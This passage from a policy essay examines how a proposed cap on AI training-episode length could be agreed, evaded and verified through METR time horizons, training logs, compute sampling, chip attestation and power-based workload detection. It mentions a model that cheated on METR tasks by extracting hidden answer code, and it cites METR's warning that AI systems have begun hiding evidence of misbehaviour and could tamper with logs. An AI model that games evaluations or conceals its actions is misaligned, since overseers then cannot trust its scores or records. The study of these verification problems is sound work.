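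Developers could try to get the same result without an agreement. Anthropic could announce a cap, publish enough evidence for others to check, and keep the cap only while its competitors did something similar. Each competitor could then decide independently whether to follow. The repeated-game condition requires only that developers can observe and respond to one another. But a public offer to cap "if others do" might itself become evidence of an agreement, and developers would struggle to settle on one definition without discussing the details.

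A statutory cap would avoid most of these problems, because developers would be obeying the law, and they can generally lobby for it together without violating the Sherman Act. Passing one would be politically difficult, however. Trump has called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, and Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for regulation. He suspects they want to keep out competitors. *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news article, notes that Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, which may improve the chances of legislation. But Trump could still veto a bill, and current proposals don't address training length.

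Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further and have proposed banning AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Like the ban that Cohen, Kolt and colleagues proposed, their ban would target what the finished system can do, not how long its training episodes were.

### Who would stay outside

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, thinks developers already have strong incentives to move safely, so they don't need to coordinate their pace. But Meta signed the White House accord, and the chief scientist of its AI division signed the July letter. According to 李, public opposition from Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang stalled a White House plan for a public-private regulator. SAFA's planners don't expect to include Meta or most open-weight developers in the first round of assessments, but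 might include them later if their models become capable enough.

Developers who support slowing down also may not support a cap on episode length. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk endorsed Amodei's appeal, but then said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could hold new capabilities back from release. A developer following Musk's approach could train a model on month-long episodes and keep it for its own research. If the cap is meant to prevent models from learning distant goals, withholding the model from customers wouldn't achieve that, because the model may already have learned them in training.

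Chinese developers have little reason to join an agreement written by their American competitors. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei combined his call for a slowdown with support for stricter controls on chip exports and measures against unauthorized distillation. Tom's Hardware quotes a China Daily comment that a safety framework that excludes China "is not quite global". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the Global Times called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. These are reactions from Chinese state newspapers, not statements by Chinese laboratories, but the laboratories would find it hard to accept a limit that official media had described this way.

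A cap that left out some developers might last only until those outsiders caught up. Amodei estimates that they are rarely more than six to twelve months behind. If job lengths again double every four months without a cap and every six months with one, an outsider that starts six months behind would catch up with the capped developers in 18 months, and one that starts twelve months behind would catch up in 36. Catching up might take longer in practice, because outsiders that learn partly by distilling American models would have worse long trajectories to copy.

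Open-weight models create a harder problem, because even if every major laboratory in the United States and China accepted the cap, a software company could download a capped open-weight model and continue training it on its own week-long projects. The agreement would have to bind anyone with enough computing power to do this, or forbid the release of weights for models above some level of capability. Open-weight developers would have good reason to see a ban on releases as an attempt to put them out of business.

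Outsiders can weaken an agreement without matching the leaders. If they take some of the long jobs, each member loses more by complying and gains less from the others' compliance. With the invented figures in the table, the time allowed for detection falls from 12 months to less than 5. A small group could still keep to a cap as long as its models were clearly better than everyone else's at everything except very long jobs.

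### A narrow limit or a general slowdown

Developers might find it easier to agree on a training-horizon cap than on slowing AI progress overall. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when AI systems above a specified capability level are developed in a jurisdiction. To pace progress this way, developers would have to agree on how to measure capability, where to set the level and what to do when a model unexpectedly exceeds it. A cap would at least limit something they choose themselves, the length of training episodes. They could still increase model size, improve their data and release products on their own schedule.

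A cap also doesn't require developers to recognize danger after they have created it. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause when a model fails. Under that scheme, a developer with a valuable new model has to interpret an ambiguous result while its competitors wait for the answer. With a cap, everyone knows the limit before training starts. However, a cap burdens developers all the time, whereas a scheme triggered by failed tests burdens them relatively little until a model fails.

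A common cap would be hard to agree on because it restricts one of the things customers value most in new models and affects developers very unevenly. Suppose two developers each have $50 billion in annual revenue and a 40% margin on lost sales. If the first earns 25% of its revenue from jobs that need long training, a cap costs it up to $5 billion a year. If the second earns 3% from such jobs, it loses up to $600 million, and might even gain overall because its competitor's best product gets worse. The second developer would support a strict cap, and the first would suspect it of doing so for commercial advantage. In principle the second could compensate the first, but a payment from one competitor to another for making a worse product would be very hard to defend in court.

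Competitors would also disagree about which unit to limit. A developer whose systems rely on hundreds of parallel subagents would prefer a limit on hours, while one with very large context windows would accept a limit on the number of windows. A developer could negotiate for a definition that barely restricted its own methods and still claim to support the cap.

The length of the limit matters more than whether the agreement is narrow. If Rohin Shah's forecast is right, developers would give up almost nothing today under a one-month cap, and they would gain so little by secretly violating it that even slow detection might be enough to deter them. A one-hour cap would exclude work that customers already pay for, so I think developers would find it harder to agree on than a modest general delay, such as Amodei's waiting period.

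A one-month cap would constrain developers only once they wanted to train on projects longer than a month. By then, demand for long jobs would have grown, increasing the reward for breaking the agreement. In the table, tripling the monthly gain cuts the time allowed for detection from 12 months to 4.

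## What can be inferred from released models and public records

A shared cap on episode length lasts only if outsiders discover violations quickly. In the hypothetical case of a developer that secretly trains on long episodes, competitors had 12 months to notice, but only 4 once demand for long jobs had tripled. Outsiders can't see the training runs, but they can test the released model, read what the developer publishes, and track its purchases and hiring.

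### How much a long time horizon proves

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that a developer has broken a one-hour cap. METR then reports a long time horizon for the developer's new model, meaning that it completes half of the tasks that take skilled people many hours. Suppose also that 90% of violators would have such a model, and so would 50% of developers that comply. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a violation is now

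(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.50) = 0.09 / 0.54 ≈ 17%

Out of 100 developers in this position, 9 violators and 45 compliant developers would have a long horizon. Finding a long horizon therefore multiplies the odds of a violation by a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.50, or 1.8. The outsider would need a ratio of 9 to raise the probability of a violation from 10% to 50%, and a ratio of 81 to raise it from 10% to 90%.

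With the same numbers, a short horizon would lower the suspicion from 10% to about 2%. But a violator could keep its best model for its own research and release a weaker one.

The 50% figure for compliant models is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. No developer is known to have trained a frontier model under a cap, so nobody knows how often such a model would still reach a long horizon. If only 10% could, the same test result would raise the estimated probability of a violation to 50%.

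### Short-trained models that keep working

Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, trained an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to do everyday tasks in nine simulated applications. Training episodes stopped after 50 turns or 32,000 tokens. When the team raised the limits to 100 turns and 61,000 tokens for testing, the success rate rose from 79.5% to 83.2% on ordinary tasks, and from 54.6% to 66.1% on a harder set that includes applications the model had never used. Useful work at turn 90 therefore does not show that an agent trained on 90-turn episodes.

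The number of attempts at each training task is less visible, but it mattered more on the ordinary tasks. When the team cut it from 32 to 8, the success rate fell by 16.4 points, though the model also got less training overall. A high score can therefore come from more attempts at short tasks.

Other models generalise much less. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model learned from worked examples to complete every 4-step task, but it completed only 25% of 8-step tasks and no 16-step tasks. For that model, success at 16 steps would be good evidence of training on longer tasks. But it is much smaller than commercial models and learned by imitation, so it's a poor guide to how a frontier model would generalise after reinforcement learning.

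Training on longer episodes can lower a model's score. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) compared training limits of 15 and 50 turns. The 50-turn limit improved results on AppWorld, but it made training unstable and results worse on BFCL, a tool-use benchmark. Poor performance on long tasks therefore does not prove that a developer complied with a limit on episode length.

The harness adds to the uncertainty because it can link many short sessions to complete a project lasting weeks. A customer who sees only the finished software may not know how many sessions it took.

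### What METR's numbers can bear

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A one-hour cap on training episodes therefore leaves room for tasks that take a person several hours. An agent's running time can far exceed its time horizon. METR put the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, while OpenAI says it has seen that model work on one task for more than 24 hours.

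Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task suite it was then using. Its attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, shows how uncertain they can get. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
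|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. An accuser could cite the third and the developer could cite the first, though both come from the same test runs.

Smaller choices also affect the estimated horizons. In a note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reported that correcting one statistical mistake had cut recent models' estimates by up to 20%. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical essay, counts only 14 tasks in the length range it examines, so one or two extra successes raise the result considerably. It suggests that a developer could gain those successes by buying similar tasks from data vendors. Those tasks could all be short enough to fit under the cap on episode length.

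*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer suite, which METR published on November 20. It includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), so the 16-hour warning applies to the older suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. An agent working at five times human speed would take 8 hours to finish a 40-hour task. A developer with a one-hour cap on training episodes would need a model that generalises very well, or a good harness, to finish tasks that long. Longer tasks could therefore make the test more informative, but only if someone found out how far models trained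 under such a cap can get.

The length of task that agents can complete also varies with the kind of work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using internal data from OpenAI and Google, that agents manage much shorter tasks in real research than on benchmarks. A developer suspected of exceeding a limit on training episode length could point to its agents' short task lengths in real work, regardless of how it had trained them.

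METR doesn't test every model either. By early September, its public tracker had no horizons for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3.

### Looking for a break at the cap

An experiment with run-time limits gives outsiders a reason to doubt that a model trained on episodes of up to 20 steps would do well until step 20 and then fail abruptly. In *CLASHarness*, Lai, Zhong and colleagues (2026) gave agents 600 office and operations tasks in which other agents' reports conflict with the evidence. For example, another agent might report that a software update is healthy while a dashboard shows it failing. The reference solutions took between 7 and 18 steps. The team first stopped each agent after 20 steps, then repeated the tasks with a limit of 40.

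| Model | Success, 20 steps | Success, 40 steps | Attempts that hit the 20-step limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.2% | 27.0% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.8% | 21.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 20.3% | 27.2% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.8% | 29.2% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3.0% | 13.0% | 89.2% |

Claude Opus 5 gained only 1.8 points because it had nearly always finished before step 20. Gemini 3.8 Flash more than doubled its success rate because it investigated at length before acting. Gemini 3.5 Flash spent many of its extra steps rereading files and repeating commands, and still hit the limit in 44.1% of attempts.

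Lai and colleagues varied how long finished models could act, not how long their training episodes were. The 20-step limit stopped the agents from continuing, yet it barely affected the performance of two of them. A cap on training episode length doesn't stop a released model from running longer, so its effect on performance should be even harder to detect. The steep gain for Gemini 3.8 Flash could also easily be mistaken for a sign of a training limit, but Lai and colleagues attribute it to the way the model explores.

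METR's published horizons would not show a sudden drop in success at the cap, because METR fits a smooth curve to the results. Results on individual tasks could show one, but reliably telling a 60% success rate just below the cap from a 50% rate just above it takes nearly 400 independent tasks on each side. METR's older suite appears to have only about 170 tasks in total, since a full evaluation takes about 1,000 runs at six runs per task. Repeated runs add less information than the same number of new tasks would, because an agent tends to succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others.

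Training on longer trajectories may detectably change how persistently a model works. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) trained command-line agents on example trajectories of different lengths. Raising the length from 12,000 to 16,000 tokens barely changed the number of successes achieved by recovering from errors (from 82 to 83), but the average successful run grew from 10.8 to 12.7 steps. This difference is small, and a developer could produce or hide it by instructing the model when to give up.

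### What developers disclose about training

Research papers often state their training limits. *Long-MDR* (2026), a paper on agents that use text and images to research questions, gives its final limit as 75 tool turns. If the agreed cap were 60, that figure would show a violation, with no need to infer one from the model's performance. Disclosure needn't be a burden, since Pu and colleagues fit their limits into one line of a table.

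Product announcements are useful when they describe training. OpenAI's statement that it "natively trained" GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to work across several context windows would be an admission of a violation if training episodes were capped at one window. It wouldn't show a violation of a one-hour cap, because several windows can fit into an hour. Documentation that gives only a maximum session length describes a run-time limit, so it isn't evidence about training.

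System cards, the reports that developers publish about a model's capabilities and safety, could state the longest training episode and the latest consequence that affected a score, but they cover only the model on sale. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, according to the card for Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.7. METR's estimate was higher because it included unreleased models. A developer could likewise publish an accurate card for a capped model while training an uncapped one for internal use.

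Outside evaluators sometimes learn more than they can publish. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement when it assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and OpenAI had to approve the text of its report. The report found "no risk-critical changes to affordances, architectures or training incentives", which is reassuring about the specific risks METR was assessing but doesn't give an episode length.

The same difficulty arose at Anthropic in the autumn. Infobae reports that METR saw data on training and computing at Anthropic and interviewed staff, but that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. A developer could give the same reason for withholding the length of its training episodes, and it might be true.

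### Purchases, job advertisements and staff

Developers can buy training environments, the simulated workplaces and graded tasks in which agents practise. Suppose a leaked order is for 2,000 tasks that would each take a skilled person 40 hours. This would be weak evidence about a cap on agent time, since the agent may be much faster and the developer may want the tasks only for testing. An order for tasks that compute the training reward after three days would be much harder to explain under a one-hour cap, although the buyer could still say that it had cancelled the project or meant to shorten the tasks.

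A job advertisement for an engineer to work on "long-horizon reinforcement learning" is weaker evidence. A developer that complied with a limit on episode length would also need such engineers, to get the most out of short episodes. "Long" might mean forty minutes, and the advertisement describes work that is planned and may not have happened.

Combining these signals as if they were independent would be a mistake, because customers' demand for long jobs could explain a long horizon, an order for difficult tasks and an advertisement without any violation. Doing so with four signals, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.8, would raise a 10% suspicion to about 54%.

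Staff know more than outsiders, but their public remarks are often too imprecise to establish how long training episodes are. Rohin Shah has said that, for now, developers run reinforcement learning over "a week at most". OpenAI has since written about models whose actions may unfold over "hours, days, or even weeks", but it was describing models in use and the difficulty of monitoring them, so the remark does not show that it trains on episodes longer than a week. Even honest estimates can be far off. In informal polls, Anthropic employees put their own speed-up from AI at up to 12 times, which METR regarded as very weak evidence about the company as a whole. METR estimated the speed-up in the company's progress at about 2 times.

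A named employee who had worked on the training run and could produce its settings would be a different matter.

### Accusations and requests for inspection

If the probability of a violation is only 17%, five out of six accusations would be false, and a false accusation could end the agreement. Much weaker evidence can justify a request for inspection, provided the inspection is quick and keeps trade secrets confidential. The table ranks the signals from strongest to weakest. The likelihood ratios are rough guesses.

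| Signal | Likelihood ratio | A 10% suspicion becomes | What it could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own statement of a training limit above the cap | 200 | 96% | An accusation |
| A first-hand staff account with authentic training records | 50 | 85% | An accusation, after the developer has had a chance to respond |
| An order for training tasks whose scoring takes longer than the cap | 5 | 36% | A request for inspection |
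| A long measured time horizon | 1.8 | 17% | A request for inspection |
| Job advertisements for work on long tasks | 1.5 | 14% | A request only alongside other evidence |
| Unusual persistence, or no drop in performance at the cap | 1.2 | 12% | Very little |

A careful violator would work hardest to prevent the two strongest signals. If only 5% of violators left such evidence in public, finding none would lower the estimated probability of a violation from 10% to about 9.5%.

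## Checking compliance inside the training system

An inspector with access to a developer's training system can get episode lengths from its records instead of inferring them from how a finished model behaves. The training program can record when it starts each episode and when it computes the score. But the developer controls those records, and an inspector who relies on them will miss any long episode they omit.

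### An inspection, step by step

Suppose several developers have agreed to limit reward delays to one hour and episodes to 200 tool calls. An inspection could start with each developer declaring, before every training run, which model it will train, on which tasks, with which reward programs and on which chips. The developer would also declare any training by imitation, since long trajectories could otherwise enter that way. The inspector needs no access to the training system at this stage. The declaration may be incomplete, but any omission discovered later would be a clear breach.

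During the run, the training program writes one record when an episode starts and another when it computes the score. The records include the starting files, the number of tool calls (counting those of subagents) and the time of the latest information that went into the score. The developer sends the inspector a hash of the log every hour so that later edits can be detected. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file but doesn't reveal what the file contains. The inspector also needs to read the logging code, because a hash can't show that a record was true when it was written. For example, if the program logged a day's work as 24 one-hour episodes, the log would be false but would still match its hash.

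The agents in training could also tamper with the log. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and recommended treating the tools that record their actions as security-critical. The agents should therefore have no write access to the log.

Next, the inspector compares the log with the developer's total computing use. This requires records of what each chip ran and, ideally, independent power readings. Ten thousand chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If logged training accounts for 5.5 million, customer traffic for 1.2 million, and repairs and idle time for 0.3 million, then 200,000 chip-hours are missing, enough for 20,000 ten-hour episodes using one chip each. The inspector can't tell from this comparison what the missing hours were used for. If the estimates are only accurate to within 5%, even a perfect match could hide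 360,000 chip-hours.

The inspector then reads the trajectories of a sample of episodes. This can reveal an episode that supposedly took an hour but started halfway through a longer job. It also exposes the developer's tasks, and perhaps customers' code, to the inspector.

For each sampled episode, the inspector examines the reward code and saved files for late results, shared rewards and estimates added at the cut-off. They can also rerun the reward code to see if it gives the same score. These checks require access to source code, saved environments and any grader model, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. The inspector also needs the grader's training history, because they can't tell from the model alone whether it learned from long-run results.

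Developers can be mistaken about what their scores depend on. Webull, an investment platform, reports that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described models' reasoning accidentally leaking into reward calculations. Anthropic estimated that this affected at least 2.7% of episodes for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The fault was unrelated to episode length, but a late consequence could also enter a score by accident.

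Finally, the inspector investigates any discrepancies by taking more samples and interviewing staff. METR's similar proposal for investigating AI incidents includes reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Unaccounted-for chip-hours may turn out to come from a crashed job that nobody logged. The inspector can establish that episodes ran too long without establishing that anyone intended it, so the agreement has to specify how many accidental violations it tolerates.

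### How many episodes to sample

If 1% of the logged episodes break the cap, the chance that 300 random ones all comply is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

so the inspector misses every violation about 5% of the time. Long episodes usually take more computing power, and the inspector can use this by choosing random moments of logged chip time and opening whichever episode was running. If a share f of episodes is long, and each uses k times as much compute as a short one, the long ones take up a share

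w = fk / (fk + 1 − f)

of the compute. With f at 1% and k at 100, w is about 50%, and five samples miss all the long episodes only 3% of the time. The table shows how many samples give a 95% chance of finding at least one violation, again assuming that long episodes use 100 times the compute.

| Share of episodes that break the cap | Random episodes needed | Samples needed when weighted by compute |
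|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 5 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 32 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 302 |

Weighting the sample by compute doesn't help the inspector find episodes that are long only because the reward is late. A forty-minute bug fix that is scored on crash reports two weeks later uses no more compute than any other forty-minute episode. To find such cases, the inspector would have to weight the sample by the time between the start of an episode and its score.

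The inspector samples episodes because the recorded times may have been falsified. If the times were certain to be right, the inspector could simply sort the log and look at the longest episode. The value of sampling therefore depends on how well the inspector can recognise a disguised episode. If they recognise only half of the disguised episodes they open, the chance of missing every violation rises to about 22% for the 300 random episodes and 24% for the five weighted ones.

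These checks fail if the developer leaves runs out of the log. If it trains on long episodes in a separate cluster and logs only the compliant ones, the log will contain no violations for an inspector to find, however many episodes they open.

### Finding undeclared training

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, distinguish checking declared work from finding undeclared work. They describe six sources of evidence that could eventually help with both: security features in the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They think developers or states could probably get around the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress.

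In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposes a system in which each chip, at random moments, saves a copy of the part of the model in its memory and logs a hash of it. The developer must then produce a training transcript, meaning the data, settings and intermediate versions of the model that led to that copy. Inspectors rerun selected segments of the training on computers that they and the developer both trust, and check that the results roughly match. They use a registry of chip owners to find out which chips exist and whom to ask about them.

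This depends on hardware attestation, a cryptographic way for a chip to report which built-in software it is running. Someone with unlimited physical access can defeat attestation, so Shavit would also have inspectors visit a random sample of chips and look for tampering. If a training run lasts as long as the period between inspections, the number of chips they need to inspect in that period is

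s ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − u(1 − e^(−rT)))

where p is the desired chance of catching the run, u is the share of the developer's chips it uses, r is the average number of copies each chip saves per day, and T is the length of the run in days. Shavit's example sets r at 0.1 and T at 30, so about 95% of the chips involved hold at least one incriminating copy. For a developer with 100,000 chips, catching a run of about 10²⁵ operations with 90% probability takes 771 chip inspections a year. Catching one the size of GPT-3's, which is about 32 times smaller, takes around 24,300.

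The method is still a design, and Shavit leaves a secure and efficient version to future work. Researchers have tested related schemes for proving who trained a model, but others have found ways to fake the proof.

### Why total compute is easier to check

The number of chips a developer owns limits how much computation it can do. Episode length has no such physical limit, and depends on how the software divides up the work and when it computes a score. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) centers its analysis on limits on pre-training compute, as a stand-in for the harder question of which development is dangerous.

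Violations of a compute limit are also large by definition, but a developer could break an episode cap with 10,000 ten-hour episodes, which at one chip each would use about 4,200 chip-days. That is close to Shavit's figure for training GPT-3 on modern chips, so inspectors would again need more than 20,000 chip inspections a year for a 90% chance of catching the violation. Baker and colleagues restrict their analysis to activities that use thousands of chips for several months, while these episodes could finish in a day on 4,200 chips.

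An inspector who finds the right chip still has to establish how long the episodes were. Rerunning a segment of training can confirm that certain trajectories and scores produced a certain update. It can't confirm when the developer computed those scores, because a score of 1 changes the model in the same way after an hour as after two weeks.

Shavit considers having developers commit to their training data before a run starts, so that they can't invent a convenient transcript afterwards. He notes that this doesn't obviously work for reinforcement learning, where the model's own attempts produce the data, but a developer could still commit to its tasks and reward programs. To stop a developer from reporting one long run as many short ones, Shavit would require every run to start from random parameters that inspectors can verify. Episodes can't all start from nothing, because a coding task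 needs some code to work on. The developer could instead register the starting files beforehand, which would stop it from carrying results from one episode into the next.

### Telling training from ordinary use

A developer could also hide training among the work its models do for customers. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) describes a detector that uses measurements of the electric current of a GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models. The detector distinguished training from ordinary use and from unrelated computing with 97% accuracy, on models that were not used to develop it. The training step that updates the model's parameters was especially easy to recognise.

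*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a detector that needs no examples of training. Kimpson recorded one GPU's supply current while it was idle and while it served a small model with 168 million parameters. The detector raises an alarm at anything unlike those recordings. It caught all 188 stretches of training hidden among ordinary use, typically within 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

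These demonstrations used single GPUs, and disguises can defeat them. Kimpson reports that one disguise cut the detection rate in Gargiulo and Kulp's experiment to between 48% and 88%, and that a separate test for parameter updates brought it back to at least 98%. Kimpson didn't try that disguise. The new detector also depends on honest recordings of the permitted work. When Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm threshold, the detector completely missed one form of hidden training and gave no sign of a problem. For whole data centres, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses modelled power traces, not measured ones.

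The larger problem for a cap on episode length is that reinforcement learning consists partly of ordinary use. While an agent attempts a task, the chips generate text as they would for a customer, and only the later update looks like training. A power meter might reveal an undeclared update, but not whether the attempts behind it took forty minutes or four days. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction may become less reliable in general as training and use converge. An inspector would also have to trace where trajectories go after the agent finishes, because a customer's three-day project that complied with the cap when it ran would break it if the developer later trained on the result.

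### What evaluators have been given

The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit could do much of this inspection. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes METR's and SecureBio's terms at Anthropic, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the agreements OpenAI signed on November 16. The table also includes METR's separate review of how fast Anthropic's models are improving.

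| Evaluator and developer | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR, embedded at Anthropic | Internal systems, roughly like Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| METR, review of progress at Anthropic | Reinforcement learning metrics, training compute by area, scores of unreleased models, staff interviews | 11 weeks; Anthropic redacted much of the key evidence |
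| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review of one chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| METR at OpenAI | Saved versions of the model, training trajectories and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run; looks for misaligned behaviour |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected training data, saved versions of models, records of interventions in training | Four months; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
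| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, alignment tests and their results | Six weeks; can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

METR's agreement with OpenAI comes closest to the sampling step. METR can read trajectories from the company's largest reinforcement learning run, so it can presumably see how long they are. But it can't use one run to check whether others are missing from the records, and its task is to look for misbehaviour. thezvi points out that none of OpenAI's four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, as an inspector of a cap would have to. The evaluators also have no access to OpenAI's internal chat and can talk only to certain staff.

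METR's six embedded staff at Anthropic seem better placed to check whether records are complete, because their access isn't tied to a single run. They have company hardware and office space. They aren't allowed to see model architecture, but that shouldn't matter much, since episode length doesn't depend on it. But neither company is known to have asked an evaluator to verify episode lengths.

METR's review of Anthropic's progress shows that a developer will open sensitive training data to outsiders. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German repost of METR's report, lists reinforcement learning metrics and training compute by area among the material METR saw. Rodriguez adds in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's access had limits but went further than METR had expected. The developer still decides whether to grant such access and which evaluator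 receives it. Tom's Guide notes that Anthropic directly pays Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, and that the two companies already run a joint business group.

### Reports from staff and what the law requires

Engineers who work on a secret training run know how long its episodes are. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but say their effectiveness depends on the number and loyalty of the people involved. If 20 people know about a violation and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance of at least one report is 64%, compared with 23% if only five people know.

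Those chances aren't independent, because one dismissal can discourage everyone. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a repost of a CNBC story, reports that OpenAI fired three employees in the autumn of 2026 for violating its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were actually fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI is right about the reason, an engineer who has seen a training log with day-long episodes might hesitate to show it to METR.

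Under OpenAI's agreement with Apollo, if an engineer told Apollo about day-long episodes, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could still disclose the refusal. A protected channel for reporting violations of a cap would need to let staff hand over training records confidentially, without their employer's consent.

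Current law does little to help inspectors check training details. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and protects certain employees who report serious dangers or violations of the law. It does not require developers to disclose how long their training episodes are. If a developer put a cap on episode length in its framework, California could enforce it, but the developer could still amend the framework. An audit law, in Illinois or elsewhere, would have the same limitation if auditors only compared a developer's conduct with its own framework.

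The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their training methods, main design choices and computing use, and to give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. The European Commission can also demand access to a model, including through its source code, to evaluate it. A regulator could reasonably ask about episode length under these powers, but the Act sets no limit on it, and the documentation duty doesn't give the regulator a continuous, tamper-proof log of every episode.

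### Trade secrets and foreign developers

Anthropic redacted METR's review partly because the details were commercially sensitive, according to a statement by co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls, Outside Research Group* (2026). He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

An inspector of a cap could publish far less than METR wanted to, because the public needs to know only whether the longest delay was under an hour. Shavit suggests that the developer load its records onto a small, disconnected computing cluster that both sides trust, where agreed programs would check them and release only the result. For an episode cap, that result could be just the longest delay and the highest number of tool calls. Inspectors would still have to examine suspicious trajectories themselves, and developers have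 some reason to worry about what happens to the data. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached no sensitive information.

Foreign developers would have to trust the inspectors as well. A Chinese laboratory is unlikely to admit an evaluator that its American competitors chose. Shavit envisages an international consortium like the one that inspects nuclear facilities, and suggests moving chips to a neutral site if a country won't let inspectors into its data centres. The number of inspectors needed depends heavily on how small a violation they have to catch. With 10 million chips worldwide and 1,000 inspections per inspector each year, Shavit's figures imply about 77 inspectors for runs of 10²⁵ operations and about 2,430 for smaller runs, the size of GPT-3's. The International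 Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

Many chips already in use lack the necessary security features, and Shavit doubts that governments could locate all of them. A small company that continues training an open-weight model on week-long projects could easily use too little compute for any of these systems to detect. Shavit would treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit. That is fair for a developer that has signed the agreement, but one that never joined can refuse an inspection without breaking any promise.
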